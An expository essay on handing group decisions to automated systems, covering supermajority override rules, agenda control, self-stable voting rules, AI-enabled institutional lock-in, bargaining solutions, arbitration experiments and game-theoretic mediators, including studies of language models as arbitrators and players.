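These bounds allow for every possible combination of preferences, but most groups are less divided than the worst case. Caplin and Nalebuff (1988), in *On 64%-Majority Rule*, found that a 64 per cent majority is enough to avoid cycles if the population has sufficiently similar attitudes. They assume limits on both the form of individual preferences and how those preferences vary across the population.

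In the simplest version, each voter has an ideal budget and prefers whichever proposal is closer to it. The ideal budgets fill a region without gaps or dents, either evenly or with a density that falls away smoothly (a concave density). No rival can then replace the average of all the ideal budgets if an override needs 64 per cent of the vote. If the ideal budgets are spread evenly over d dimensions, no rival can win more than 1 − (d/(d + 1))ᵈ of the vote against the average. This limit is 50 per cent for one dimension and about 56 per cent for two, and it approaches 63.2 per cent as d grows.

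An automated system that knew the ideal budgets of a large electorate could therefore adopt their average. If replacing that budget required 64 per cent of the vote, it would be protected however many departments it covered. This protection fails if the electorate is polarised. If 70 per cent of voters want a budget of 10 million and 30 per cent want 20 million, the average is 13 million, and the 70 per cent would want to replace it and have enough votes to do so. The result also does not apply to a committee of five, which is too small for its members' ideals to fill a region in the way the result requires.

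Supermajority rules may look stable because voters seldom reach the required majority. In *Probabilities of preferences and cycles with super majority rules*, Tovey (1997) studied a model in which preferences over many options vary randomly. Cycles become rare whenever the required majority is above one half, "for the disappointing reason that preferences are rare", meaning that the required number of voters seldom agree that one option is better than another. A supermajority override rule keeps the system's decisions in place mainly because members can hardly ever use it.

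### Control of the agenda

When the core is empty, the order of the proposals can matter more than what the members want. Suppose there is also a budget D that is the same as B except for a wasteful consulting contract, and every member ranks D just below B. The system chooses B, and three votes can override it. Someone proposes A, which replaces B by 3 votes to 2, then C, which replaces A by 3 to 2, and finally D, which replaces C by 4 to 1. After three overrides, the committee has a budget that all five members like less than the system's original choice.

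In 1976 the American political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that majority rule is generally unstable in this way when options vary in two or more dimensions. If voters prefer proposals closer to their ideals and every proposal can be beaten by another, some sequence of majority votes leads from any option to any other. A person with agenda control, meaning power over which options the group considers and in what order, could in principle obtain almost any result. According to *Bonding, Structure and the Stability of Political Parties*, this instability affects every rule under which nobody holds a veto, although Greenberg's bound implies that, under a rule requiring a large majority, it appears only when options vary in enough dimensions.

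McKelvey's theorem shows that such a path exists, but not that committees follow it. For a committee to follow it, the person setting the agenda would need to know everyone's preferences, and the members would have to vote at each step for whichever option they liked better, without considering what would come next.

### Members who look ahead

*Stability of Decision Systems under Majority Rule* (Rubinstein, 1980) models more careful voters. A member refuses to replace one option with another if a majority could then replace the second with something the member likes less than the first. An option is stable if no coalition of such voters would replace it.

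The budget committee then stops overriding the system, even with a quota of three. Suppose the system chooses A. Members 3, 4 and 5 prefer C, but B could then replace C, and member 5 likes B least. Member 5 therefore votes to keep A, and the override fails. If the system chooses B, members 1 and 2 vote to keep it for the same reason, because replacing it with A could lead to C. If the system chooses C, it also survives, although four members prefer B, because members 3 and 4 fear that A would then replace B.

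Rubinstein proved that at least one option is always stable in this sense when there are finitely many options and nobody is indifferent between any two. But a stable option can be one that everybody likes less than another. In one of his examples, three voters all prefer option b to option a but keep a. One fears that b would lead to c and another fears that it would lead to d, so at most one voter is willing to switch. Rubinstein regards this as a weakness of the solution, since voters who fear c might notice that a majority could also move directly from a to c.

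Members have this fear only if one override can follow another. If the rules allow only one override per decision, members can safely vote for what they prefer, and the committee replaces A with C, B with A, and C with B. Designers who wanted the committee to end up with B would therefore have to make the system announce C.

### Rules that restrict the alternatives

Legislatures pass laws that last for decades, which is hard to explain if majority rule is as unstable as McKelvey's theorem suggests. The economist Gordon Tullock asked why there was so much stability, and in 1981 Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast answered that institutions produce it by limiting which options a majority can compare. For example, a legislative committee may be able to block bills in its own field, or a speaker may decide what comes to a vote. An outcome that would lose to some rival in an open vote can last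 because the rules keep that rival from coming to a vote. They called such an outcome a structure-induced equilibrium.

Such a rule would be easy to add to the delegation. Suppose C is last year's budget, and members may override the system only by returning to C. If the system chooses B, only member 5 wants an override, so B stands. A majority still prefers A to B, but no procedure allows a vote between them. If the system had chosen A, three members would have voted to return to C. So whoever chooses the fallback option also determines which of the system's decisions last.

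Members could instead try to settle decisions by trading votes, but Shepsle and Weingast point out that legislatures have no court to enforce these trades. Software could carry out the promises automatically. Mediators in game theory make cooperation stable in a similar way, by acting for the players who use them. Shepsle and Weingast thought a general rule usually took less effort than a new contract for every vote. They note that a rule that a simple majority can suspend gives no more stability than majority rule itself.

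### The losers turn to the system

The political scientist William Riker doubted that institutions could stabilize majority rule for long. In *Implications from the Disequilibrium of Majority Rule for the Study of Institutions* (1980), he calls them "congealed tastes" and "unstable constants". People who keep losing under a rule have a reason to change it, so their preferences about outcomes become preferences about rules. If majorities can cycle among policies, they may also be able to cycle among institutions.

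The losers under an automated decider can try to change the system, its objective or its model version. Suppose the committee can set its system to use the Borda count, which selects B, or instant runoff, which selects A because it eliminates C and passes member 5's vote to A. In a third setting, a language model judges the budgets on their merits, and everyone knows that the current version favours C. Majority votes would then cycle among the settings as they do among the budgets. Members 1, 2 and 5 would vote to change from Borda to the runoff, members 3, 4 and 5 from the runoff to the language model, and members 1 to 4 from the language model back to Borda.

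A model update can also change the outcome without any vote on the settings. If the next version favours A instead of C, members 3, 4 and 5 lose what they gained by choosing the language model and have a reason to demand the old version back. A rule that protects the system's decisions therefore settles only part of the dispute if it leaves updates to a routine maintenance contract.

Shepsle and Weingast accepted that Riker's objection had merit but gave reasons why institutions might change less often than policies. Groups often require more than a simple majority to change their rules. People who try to change the rules and fail may suffer for it, whereas people who make proposals in McKelvey's model risk nothing. There is also usually a clear status quo, which stays in place unless a specific alternative defeats it. These reasons also apply to an automated decider, although changing a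 software setting may be much easier than reforming a legislature.

### Would members vote to keep the delegation?

Barberà and Jackson call a rule self-stable if a group using it would vote to keep it. In the dispute over settings, whether a setting passes this test depends on how many votes are needed to change it. If any three members can change the setting, none of the three settings passes. If a change needs four votes, Borda and the runoff pass, but the language model fails because members 1 to 4 would replace it with Borda.

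In that example the members knew which budget each setting would produce. A group usually adopts a system before it knows what decisions will come up, and Barberà and Jackson's model covers this case. In the model, a group will choose between the status quo and a change, and the change needs s votes to pass. Each member i knows only the probability pᵢ that they will favour the change. A member gets a utility of 1 if the group does what that member then wants, and 0 otherwise.

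The model fits an automated decider if the status quo is the system's decision and the change is an override. The override quota, s, is then the number of votes needed to override the system. If member i wants the override with probability pᵢ, i's expected utility is pᵢ times the probability that at least s − 1 of the others want it, plus (1 − pᵢ) times the probability that fewer than s of them do. A quota s is self-stable if there is no other quota that s or more members prefer to it.

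When the number of members is odd and all are equally likely to want an override, a simple majority is the only self-stable quota. This holds even if each member expects to want an override only once in a hundred years, because the quota matters only when some members do want one. If three members of a group of five want an override, any given member is more likely to be among those three than among the other two. In this model, then, trust in the system is no reason to make it hard to override.

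Differences between members can make every quota unstable. Barberà and Jackson give an example that fits the budget committee. Members 1, 2 and 3 each expect to want an override half the time, member 4 three eighths of the time, and member 5 three sixteenths of the time. Based on their expected utilities, members 1 to 3 prefer a quota of two, member 4 prefers three and member 5 prefers four. If the votes needed for an override are also enough to change the quota, then whatever the quota is, enough members will want to change it.

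| Current quota | Who votes to change it | New quota |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All five members | 2 |
| 2 | Members 4 and 5 | 3 |
| 3 | Members 1, 2 and 3 | 2 |
| 4 | Members 1 to 4 | 3 |
| 5 | All five members | 4 |

The remedy is to require more votes to change the rule than to override the system. If an override takes three votes but changing that threshold takes four, members 1 to 3 cannot lower it by themselves. In the model, requiring a simple majority for overrides and all but one member for rule changes is always self-stable when the number of members is odd.

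The common combination of a simple majority for ordinary decisions and two thirds for amendments can be unstable. Barberà and Jackson describe a group of 16 in which five members almost never want change and 11 almost always do. The 11 would prefer a quota below a simple majority for ordinary decisions, and they have just enough votes to amend the rule.

A high quota for overrides also does not protect a decision if a smaller majority can change the quota. Until 2000, school bond issues in California needed two thirds of the vote, but a simple majority could amend that requirement through a ballot proposition. Proposition 39 lowered it to 55 per cent and passed with 53.4 per cent, less than either threshold. A committee that required four votes to override its system but only three to change the procedure would have the same weakness.

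The economist Semih Koray set a harder test in 2000, which Barberà and Jackson summarise. He treated voting rules as the options and asked whether a rule would select itself. If people's preferences can vary widely enough, only dictatorships always do. A Borda system can fail this test in the budget committee when the options are itself, the runoff, the language model and a rule that always follows member 1. The runoff and the rule that follows member 1 both lead to A. If every member breaks that tie in favour of the runoff, the Borda system would choose the runoff, which scores 10 points, over itself with 8, the language model with 7 and the rule that follows member 1 with 5.

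Barberà and Jackson's test is easier to pass because it favours the existing rule, which only has to avoid defeat. That seems closer to how committees treat a system they already use. But the model deals with only two options at a time, assumes that members' wishes to override are independent, and uses those wishes as the only standard of success. It also cannot represent groups that want a high quota because they expect to make mistakes under pressure.

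### Delegations that members cannot undo

A delegation can also last too long. If revocation needs all five votes, the system keeps its authority as long as one member benefits from it, however badly it treats the other four. Barberà and Jackson say they are explaining which constitutions survive, not which are better. A sunset clause shifts the advantage to members who oppose the delegation, because the delegation ends unless enough members vote to renew it.

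Members may also lose the practical ability to revoke the delegation. If the committee's staff have forgotten how to prepare a budget, three votes may formally end the delegation but leave nobody who can do the work. Most institutions have instead struggled to make their arrangements last because they depend on people who may leave, disobey or change their minds, but advanced AI could remove that dependence.

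In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that a final decision could stay settled for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. If artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed, they argue, it would be feasible to build institutions that pursued almost any chosen goal for that long. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They do not claim that this outcome is likely or desirable.

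Their argument starts with the preservation of information. Later generations cannot learn from a written constitution what its drafters would have thought about problems they never imagined. An AI system could store a much fuller account of the drafters' values, or even act as a judge that people consult about new cases. Digital copies do not age, and error correction can keep them accurate. If a group stores the same data many times, the chance that random damage alters most of the copies falls exponentially with their number. Copies in many places would also survive any local disaster.

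The institution must then act on the stored values. The Forethought paper proposes that it regularly reset its AI systems to an earlier, well-tested state and have other systems supervise those that need to keep learning. For important decisions, it could start several copies of the original judge, give each a different summary of the case and let them discuss the answer. If some idea kept changing the systems' values, the institution could avoid that idea or, in the extreme case, stop philosophical and technological progress altogether.

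Finally, the institution must survive its opponents. States have fallen to foreign invasion, lost direction when their leaders died, changed with new technology or suffered coups. A dominant world institution would have no foreign rivals, and AI systems would not face a succession problem. Its army and police could consist of loyal AI systems, so a coup from within would lack supporters. The paper's implicit answer to Riker is that the losers may still want to change the institution, but it would no longer need their cooperation.

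### How strong is the lock-in argument?

The argument about storage is the strongest part. The argument about faithful action depends on solving the alignment problem, which is how to make advanced AI systems reliably pursue the goals that people intend. The paper accepts that nobody has solved this problem but argues that lock-in needs only an easier version, because a dominant institution could use AI of roughly human ability, test it for as long as it liked and forbid competitors from using anything more dangerous. But the institution would have these advantages only once it was dominant, and its founders would have to build and trust the AI systems before then.

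A majority vote among several copies of a judge can correct random errors but not a mistake the copies share. If the original judge misunderstood "preserve democracy", every copy would start with the same misunderstanding. Majority voting also works best for questions with two answers. With three or more, the majority preferences of copies that have read different summaries could form a cycle, as the budget committee's did, and the institution would need a further rule to settle the decision.

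Very small risks also add up over such long periods. If an institution has a one-in-a-million chance of failing permanently each year, its chance of lasting a million years is about 37 per cent. Raising that to 90 per cent would require an annual risk below about one in ten million. Testers could run thousands of simulated copies to look for rare failures, but the Forethought paper notes that they may be unable to generate some of the situations the systems will meet. It treats its conclusions about preserving information and defending against opponents as solid, and those about alignment and preventing drift as somewhat less certain.

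Dominance is probably the most demanding premise. The claim about millions of years assumes that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to create the institution and give it the means to defend itself. The paper describes disagreement between these powers as a much bigger obstacle than cost. It suggests that AI might help them compromise, since they could jointly build systems to enforce an agreement. But they would still face the difficulties of collective choice in agreeing on one set of goals, and any state that expected to lose would have strong reason to refuse while it still could.

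In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky lists lock-in among the weakest parts of his case that this century may shape the very long-run future. He calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and notes that no in-depth technical report supports it. The Forethought paper supplies much of the missing detail. It makes a good case that no known law of nature or engineering rules out a very durable institution, but it gives much less reason to expect one.

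A company or ministry could make a delegation hard to undo for ten or twenty years, without world dominance or perfect error correction, by requiring a unanimous vote to revoke it and letting its own expertise lapse. The Forethought paper also notes that an institution does not have to be fully stable from the start. Its founders could invest in durability, develop the technology and settle on their values step by step, so there may be no clear point at which lock-in happens.

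The same techniques could protect the members' right to change their minds. An institution could be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as a democratic vote. The budget committee's system would then resist tampering but always give up its authority when three members voted to revoke it. Somebody would still have to decide whether a disputed vote was valid, and if the system did, the members' power to revoke its authority would depend on its judgment.

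## The system as arbitrator or mediator between parties

In a dispute between two parties, neither side can outvote the other. Suppose a company and a union must divide a sum of money, and both get nothing unless they agree. Every division that uses the whole sum is in the core, because replacing it takes both votes and any change that helps one side hurts the other. Unlike the budget committee, which sometimes had no stable outcome, two bargainers have so many that they may never settle on one. They can ask an arbitrator to impose a division or let a game-theoretic mediator act for them.

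### Two formulas for one division

Suppose two parties are dividing 100 units. Party 1 values x units at x. Party 2 gets the remaining 100 − x and values them at their square root, so 25 units are worth half as much to it as all 100. Without an agreement, both get zero. These values, or utilities, also describe the parties' attitudes to risk. Party 2 would be equally happy with 25 units for certain or a coin toss between all 100 and nothing, whereas party 1 would want 50 units to give up the same coin toss.

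In 1950 the American mathematician John Nash set out four conditions for a solution to such problems. There should be no other agreement that both parties prefer. Parties in identical positions should get equal utilities. The result should not depend on the scale of either party's utilities, since multiplying all of party 2's numbers by ten does not change what party 2 wants. Finally, the choice should stay the same if some unchosen agreements become unavailable. This condition has the same name as Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, but it concerns what happens when the list of possible agreements shrinks.

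Only one rule meets all four conditions. It chooses the agreement that maximises (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂), where u₁ and u₂ are the parties' utilities from the agreement and d₁ and d₂ are their utilities if they fail to agree. In this case the product is x√(100 − x). It is largest when x = 2(100 − x), which gives party 1 about 66.7 units and party 2 about 33.3.

To see why no other rule works, suppose the utilities are rescaled so that failing to agree gives each party 0 and the agreement with the largest product gives each party 1. If another possible agreement gave the parties a total above 2, choosing it with a small probability and the first agreement otherwise would raise the product above 1, so no such agreement exists. Now suppose the parties could have any two utilities that add up to 2 or less. Their positions are then identical, so they must get 1 each. Removing the added agreements doesn't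 change the choice, by the last condition, and neither does restoring the original scales.

The independence condition is the most disputed of the four. Suppose each party's best possible result has a utility of 1, and Nash's formula selects an agreement worth 0.75 to each. A new agreement worth 1 to party 1 and 0.7 to party 2 then becomes possible. If the parties can also use lotteries between agreements, party 2 can now get more than before at any positive level of utility for party 1. Nash's formula nevertheless selects the new agreement, so party 2's utility falls from 0.75 to 0.7 even though its options have improved.

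In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced the independence condition with one that rules out such losses. Their solution gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could get, and makes that fraction as large as possible. In the example just given, both parties would rise from 0.75 to about 0.77. In the division of 100 units, party 1's highest possible utility is 100 and party 2's is 10, so the solution requires x/100 = √(100 − x)/10. Party 1 gets about 61.8 units, and each party gets 61.8 per cent of its highest possible utility.

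| Rule | Party 1's units | Party 2's units | Party 2's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 66.7 | 33.3 | 5.8 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 61.8 | 38.2 | 6.2 |
| Equal division | 50 | 50 | 7.1 |

The choice of formula therefore affects how much each party gets. Moving from Nash to Kalai–Smorodinsky transfers almost five units to party 2, and moving from there to equal division transfers another twelve. More computing power would not settle which rule is right, because each follows from a different view of what the parties owe each other. If a company and a union instruct a language model to "divide the money fairly", they let the model choose the rule and may never learn how it chose.

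An arbitrator that applies either formula correctly can still have false information about what the parties want and what alternatives they have. Both Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky give party 2 less than half because it is cautious about risk. Party 2 could raise its share to 50 under both formulas by appearing to value every unit equally, as party 1 does. Party 1 has a similar reason to exaggerate what it would get without an agreement. If it claimed that it could get 20 units elsewhere and the system accepted this claim, Nash's formula would raise its share from 66.7 to 73.3.

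### Conventional and final-offer arbitration

Arbitrators in labour disputes usually work from the parties' cases and offers instead of utility functions. In conventional arbitration, the arbitrator may impose any settlement that seems fair. If the parties expect a compromise, each has a reason to take an extreme position. An arbitrator who always chose the midpoint, for example, would give a union one more unit for every two it added to its demand. This is the usual explanation of the chilling effect, in which the prospect of arbitration discourages parties from making concessions. Bolton and Katok (1998), in *Reinterpreting Arbitration's Narcotic Effect*, point out substantial evidence against this explanation, since arbitrators often do not split the difference.

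Powers (2015), in *An Analysis of Dual-Issue Final-Offer Arbitration*, traces final-offer arbitration, the best-known remedy for extreme offers, to a 1966 proposal by Stevens. Each party submits one offer and the arbitrator must choose one of the two, so an extreme offer is likely to lose. Major League Baseball uses this method for salary disputes, and several American states have used versions of it for police and firefighters, who may not strike.

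Farber (1980) and Brams and Merrill (1983) modelled what offers the parties would make. In their models, the arbitrator has an ideal award in mind and picks whichever offer is closer to it. The parties don't know the ideal award, but they agree on how likely each possible value is. If the employer offers a and the union demands a higher amount b, the employer wins when the ideal award is below the midpoint of a and b.

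Suppose the union raises its demand by a small amount t. It gains t whenever it wins, so the expected gain is t times its chance of winning. But the midpoint also rises by t/2, which lowers the union's chance of winning by f × t/2, where f is the probability density of the ideal award at the midpoint. Each case it loses in this way costs it the whole gap, b − a. At the union's best demand the gain and the loss cancel, so its chance of winning equals (b − a) × f/2. The same calculation for the employer gives the same figure. Each side must therefore have a one-half chance of winning, which puts the midpoint at the median of the ideal award, m. The gap between the offers is then

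b − a = 1/f(m).

If the ideal award follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the density at the median is 1/(σ√(2π)). The gap between the two final offers is the reciprocal of that density, σ√(2π), or about 2.5 standard deviations. Final-offer arbitration therefore does not by itself make the parties' offers converge. If both expect a weekly wage of about 500 and the standard deviation is 20, the employer offers about 475 and the union demands about 525.

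A more predictable arbitrator would bring the offers closer. With a standard deviation of 5, they would be about 494 and 506. Crawford showed in 1979 that if the parties know exactly what the arbitrator thinks is fair, final-offer arbitration leads to the same outcome as conventional arbitration.

But parties can make close offers without settling. Stevens wanted the uncertainty of the result to frighten parties into agreeing by themselves. In the wage example with a standard deviation of 20, going to arbitration means an even chance of 475 or 525, and cautious parties might both prefer a certain 500. Cutting the standard deviation to a quarter narrows the choice to 494 or 506, which gives them much less to fear. For small risks, the amount a cautious party would pay to avoid arbitration is roughly proportional to the variance, so it falls to about a sixteenth.

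Many disputes involve more than one issue, such as wages and injury compensation. The arbitrator may then choose between the parties' offers issue by issue or choose one party's whole package. Stevens warned that whole packages could force a choice between two unworkable extremes. Powers reaches the opposite conclusion for two issues whose value can be measured and whose fair awards are positively correlated. If both issues are equally uncertain and the correlation is 0.5, each party's offers are, by his formula, about 13 per cent closer to the expected award under the package rule than under the issue-by-issue rule. The total award is also riskier under the package rule, which gives the parties more reason to settle.

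Applying this theory to AI is an inference, since the models were written for human arbitrators. A system that always gave the same award on the same file, and that parties could consult beforehand, would probably reduce their uncertainty. The American Arbitration Association's simulator for its AI Arbitrator suggests how such consultation might work. The model predicts that final offers would then move closer together and that fear of losing would encourage fewer settlements. However, the prediction depends on the parties' own uncertainty, and a system that gives identical answers to identical files may still be hard for them to predict if small changes in wording alter the award. The prediction also fails if only one side can afford to run hundreds of test cases, because the model assumes that both parties share the same expectations.

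### Does binding arbitration discourage bargaining?

Bolton and Katok tested the effect of arbitration. Students divided 100 chips, worth 24 cents each, with the same partner in 12 rounds. Both proposed a division, saw each other's proposal, and then chose whether to accept it or insist on their own. If both insisted, pairs in one group got nothing. In the other group, an arbitrator gave each student 45 chips on average and never more than 50, so an equal split was always at least as good for both as arbitration.

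| Arrangement | Disputes in rounds 1–6 | Disputes in rounds 7–12 |
|---|---|---|
| No arbitration | 18.0% | 6.7% |
| Arbitration throughout | 36.7% | 22.0% |
| Arbitration from round 7, average award 50 each | 12.8% | 43.6% |
| Arbitration from round 7, biased towards one side | 14.1% | 67.3% |

Arbitration roughly doubled the dispute rate in the early rounds and tripled it in the later ones. Students in both groups learned to settle, but they learned more slowly with arbitration because they lost little from a dispute. Each past dispute reduced the gap between a pair's proposals by about 9 chips without an arbitrator and about 2 chips with one.

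Disputes were most common when the arbitrator favoured one side, with an average award of 65 chips to 35. The settlements that pairs reached by themselves also shifted towards the favoured player. A biased arbitrator can therefore influence agreements even when it doesn't decide the case.

In an experiment, Farber, Currie and colleagues (1992) found that dispute rates fall as disputes become more expensive, and that final-offer arbitration produced at least as many disputes as conventional arbitration. IZA World of Labor's review *Alternative dispute resolution* describes the comparisons of the two methods as mixed overall, but says that the more recent controlled experiments consistently favour conventional arbitration. Combined arbitration, an attempt to improve the rules, uses final-offer rules only when the arbitrator's ideal award lies between the two offers. In theory, this should make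 the offers converge. Dickinson tested it in the laboratory in *A Comparison of Conventional, Final-Offer, and "Combined" Arbitration for Dispute Resolution* and found that it led to more disputes than either standard method.

The main reason seems to be optimism. If both parties believe the arbitrator agrees with them, uncertainty encourages them to fight instead of frightening them into a settlement. Dickinson showed in theory that optimism makes final offers diverge, and found in the laboratory that optimistic bargainers had more disputes.

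These experiments used small stakes and simple tasks, but real labour negotiations show a similar pattern. In 42,926 negotiations in Ontario between 1984 and 1993, bargaining units under compulsory arbitration reached an impasse 8.7 to 21.7 per cent more often than units with the right to strike, after adjustment for factors such as size and occupation. The units under arbitration were mostly in hospitals, the police, the fire service and government, so unmeasured differences may explain part of the gap.

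A narcotic effect, in the traditional sense, means that parties who use arbitration once become more likely to use it again. Campolieti and Riddell (2019), in *Interest Arbitration and the Narcotic Effect*, found this effect among Ontario police, firefighters and hospitals from 1981 to 2012, although the three sectors used arbitration at very different rates. Bolton and Katok observed slower learning, which is a weaker kind of dependence because their students' disputes still became rarer with experience.

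Bargainers can also stop using arbitration and then return to it. Bolton and Katok describe pay negotiations between teachers and school boards in British Columbia. In 1971, after the two sides agreed to set raises by a formula based on private-sector pay, only about 3 per cent of negotiations ended without a voluntary settlement. The formula produced generous raises, so the boards refused to use it again, and the share rose to over 60 per cent in 1972.

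Arbitration can lower the total cost of disputes even when it makes them more frequent. Currie and McConnell (1991), in *Collective Bargaining in the Public Sector*, found that disputes in Canada cost less under compulsory arbitration than under the right to strike. Bolton and Katok's figures show how this can happen. In the later rounds without arbitration, 6.7 per cent of rounds ended with nothing, so disputes cost an average pair about 6.7 of the 100 chips per round. With arbitration, 22 per cent of rounds ended in a dispute, but each dispute wasted only about 10 chips, so the average loss was 2.2. The case against arbitration has to rest on other drawbacks, such as awards that suit the parties badly or the loss of their ability to negotiate.

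A cheap automated arbitrator might well increase the number of disputes. In two of Bolton and Katok's other tests, disputes occurred 22.2 per cent of the time in the later rounds when the average award was about 40 chips each, and 39.5 per cent of the time when it was about 45. Parties would also lose less by failing to agree if the arbitrator charged little and answered within minutes. But if it showed both parties a likely award in advance, it could correct their optimism about the outcome. According to IZA World of Labor, bargainers in experiments had fewer disputes when they first received a non-binding recommendation, even if the arbitrator later ignored it, and even though the recommendation also made arbitration less risky.

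The order of the stages alone does not guarantee that benefit. Campolieti and Riddell (2020), in *Does Mediation-Arbitration Reduce Arbitration Rates?*, compared Ontario's firefighters with its police after mediation-arbitration, a procedure that tries mediation before a binding award, was introduced. The firefighters came to use arbitration more than the police. This may differ from the laboratory finding because the laboratory recommendation gave the parties an explicit prediction of the award, which mediation in the field does not always do.

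### Experiments with language models as arbitrators

Recent research compares language models with human arbitrators or uses them as assistants, but does not yet show how parties bargain when a model's decision will bind them. The closest comparison concerns Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. When users dispute the outcome of a bet, holders of a digital token called UMA vote on how to resolve it. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, a 2026 study, tested five language models on resolving 259 disputed markets under Polymarket's rules.

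Each model answered three times, and the researchers took its majority answer. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) concludes that models can approximate UMA's decisions but that some are more reliable than others. The researchers scored the models by their agreement with the token holders, so a model that correctly rejected a bad vote would have counted as wrong. They also told the models to search only for information from before each decision, so the test is valid only to the extent that the models complied. The models' answers did not affect any bettor's winnings or losses.

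*DRAssist* (Pawar, Apte and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that summarises a dispute, identifies the stronger party and the weak arguments, and recommends which demands to accept, but leaves the decision to a human judge. A system that made binding decisions would have to guard against problems that matter less for an assistant, including a model judge's tendency to side with the better advocate, which *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) examines.

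None of these designs can reveal a chilling or narcotic effect. Researchers could look for one by repeating Bolton and Katok's experiment with a language model as the arbitrator and letting the students practise with it beforehand. The result would show whether the earlier settlements that come from predicting its awards better outweigh the extra disputes that arise because awards are cheaper.

### Mediators that act for the parties

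An arbitrator's award binds both parties once they are in the procedure. The mediator that Monderer and Tennenholtz introduced into game theory in 2009 acts only for the players who choose to use it. Unlike a mediator in a labour dispute, it doesn't hear arguments or encourage a compromise.

The prisoner's dilemma shows what such a device can do. Two parties each choose to cooperate or defect. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) uses a version in which each party gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1, although both would prefer 2.

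The parties can now delegate their moves to a mediator with a published plan. If both delegate, it cooperates for both. If only one does, it defects for that party. Party 1's payoffs are then as follows.

| Party 1's choice | Party 2 delegates | Party 2 cooperates | Party 2 defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Cooperate | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 1 | 3 | 1 |

If party 2 delegates, party 1 gets 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by doing anything else. The same is true for party 2, so delegating is stable. It is also safe, because a party that delegates never gets less than it would by defecting. The two parties cannot both gain by leaving together, since no outcome gives each of them more than 2. The device only lets each party cooperate on the condition that the other does, without changing any payoff or forcing anyone to take part.

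Despite this result, the parties may not use the device. If party 2 is going to defect, party 1 gets 1 whether it delegates or defects, so mutual defection is also an equilibrium. Someone still has to persuade the parties that delegating will not leave them worse off than defecting.

The mediator must also have final authority over the moves delegated to it. If each party could override its own move after the mediator had committed the other to cooperate, a party that switched to defection would get 3 instead of 2, and if both switched, they would be back at 1 each. A right to override would therefore destroy the benefit of delegation in this case. The mediator must also be able to identify who has delegated and follow its plan, and the parties must believe that it will.

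Delegating can remain stable even if the mediator makes mistakes. If the mediator mistakenly cooperates with probability ε when only one party delegates, a party that defects against a delegator gets 3ε + (1 − ε), or 1 + 2ε, on average. This exceeds the 2 it would get by also delegating only if ε is above one half. But even a small ε removes the guarantee of safety, because a party that delegates while the other defects now gets 1 − ε on average instead of 1. A mediator biased towards cooperation could therefore leave the people it acts for open to exploitation.

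A mediator can also divide the gains unequally without driving either party away. Suppose that, when both delegate, the device cooperates for both half the time, and the other half it defects for party 1 and cooperates for party 2. Party 1 then averages 2.5 and party 2 averages 1. Party 2 gains nothing by delegating but cannot do better by leaving. This plan and the equal one are both stable, as was every division of the 100 units, so whoever writes the mediator's plan also decides how the gains are divided.

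Mediators can stabilise outcomes in many games besides the prisoner's dilemma. *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (2023) summarises Monderer and Tennenholtz's proofs that several kinds of mediator guarantee outcomes that no group of players would want to depart from. Another kind of mediator can promise players payments but cannot act for them. It can turn a chosen equilibrium in which no player randomises into one where each player's best choice doesn't depend on what the others do. It pays only if somebody departs from the equilibrium. Tennenholtz also showed that two parties can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played only once if each submits a program that can respond to the other's program.

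Tewolde and colleagues tested six language models as players in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. Without any mechanism, the models consistently defected. The researchers then tried four mechanisms: repeating the game, showing players each other's past behaviour, letting them delegate to a mediator, and letting them sign contracts with payments attached. Contracts and mediation produced the most cooperation between capable models. When the researchers simulated a population in which more successful strategies spread, cooperation under the mechanisms increased.

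The language models mostly gave self-interested reasons for their choices, so the result doesn't depend on their being generous. Delegating bound them, because the mediator's move determined the payoff. But the language models were the parties, and the mediator was a fixed plan they knew in advance. A language model acting as mediator would be harder to predict if it had to interpret a contract or judge whether a party had cooperated, and the argument for delegating assumes that both parties know what the mediator will do.

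## Reasons to hand over the decision, and what a human override adds

The mediator in the prisoner's dilemma helped the two parties only because neither could take back its move. Many institutions instead want a system to decide and a person to be able to overrule it. Allowing overrides loses some of the benefits of delegation. Whether it improves the decisions depends on how well the person can tell when the system is wrong.

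### The case for an automated decider

Accuracy is the most obvious reason to let a system decide. Some questions have answers that people can check later, such as whether a defendant will return to court or a new employee will stay in the job. If a group agrees on what it wants and a system predicts these outcomes better than the group's officials do, the officials will on average make things worse by overriding it.

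Consistency is another reason to hand over the decision. A program that applies a fixed model treats identical files identically, whereas two officials, or one official on different days, may treat them differently. But a flaw in the program affects every case it handles, not just the files of one careless clerk.

A program has no debts, relatives or prospect of a job with the winning bidder. Albania's government claimed this kind of advantage for Diella. The argument is strongest where officials sell individual decisions, because a briber can no longer pay one official for one contract. But people still write the system's instructions and supply its data, so a briber or a political faction can turn to them instead.

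An automated decider can also end a deadlock. Suppose the departments lose their legal power to spend if the budget committee misses its deadline. All five members might then prefer any of the three budgets to none. A system that chooses at the deadline would prevent this, but so would a coin toss, so this argument favours AI only if it would choose better than a coin. People who can count on an outside decision may also try less hard to reach their own, as Bolton and Katok's students showed.

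All these arguments except the one from commitment are compatible with letting a person occasionally overrule the system. The argument from commitment depends on people being unable to interfere.

### Committing in advance

In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed a problem called time inconsistency. A plan can be the best one when a government announces it but not when the time comes to carry it out, even if nothing unexpected has happened. For example, the budget committee might announce that it will give no extra money to departments that overspend. If the departments believe this, they stay within their budgets. But once a department has overspent and is about to close a clinic, the committee would rather pay. The departments foresee this and overspend, so the committee would be better off if it were unable to pay.

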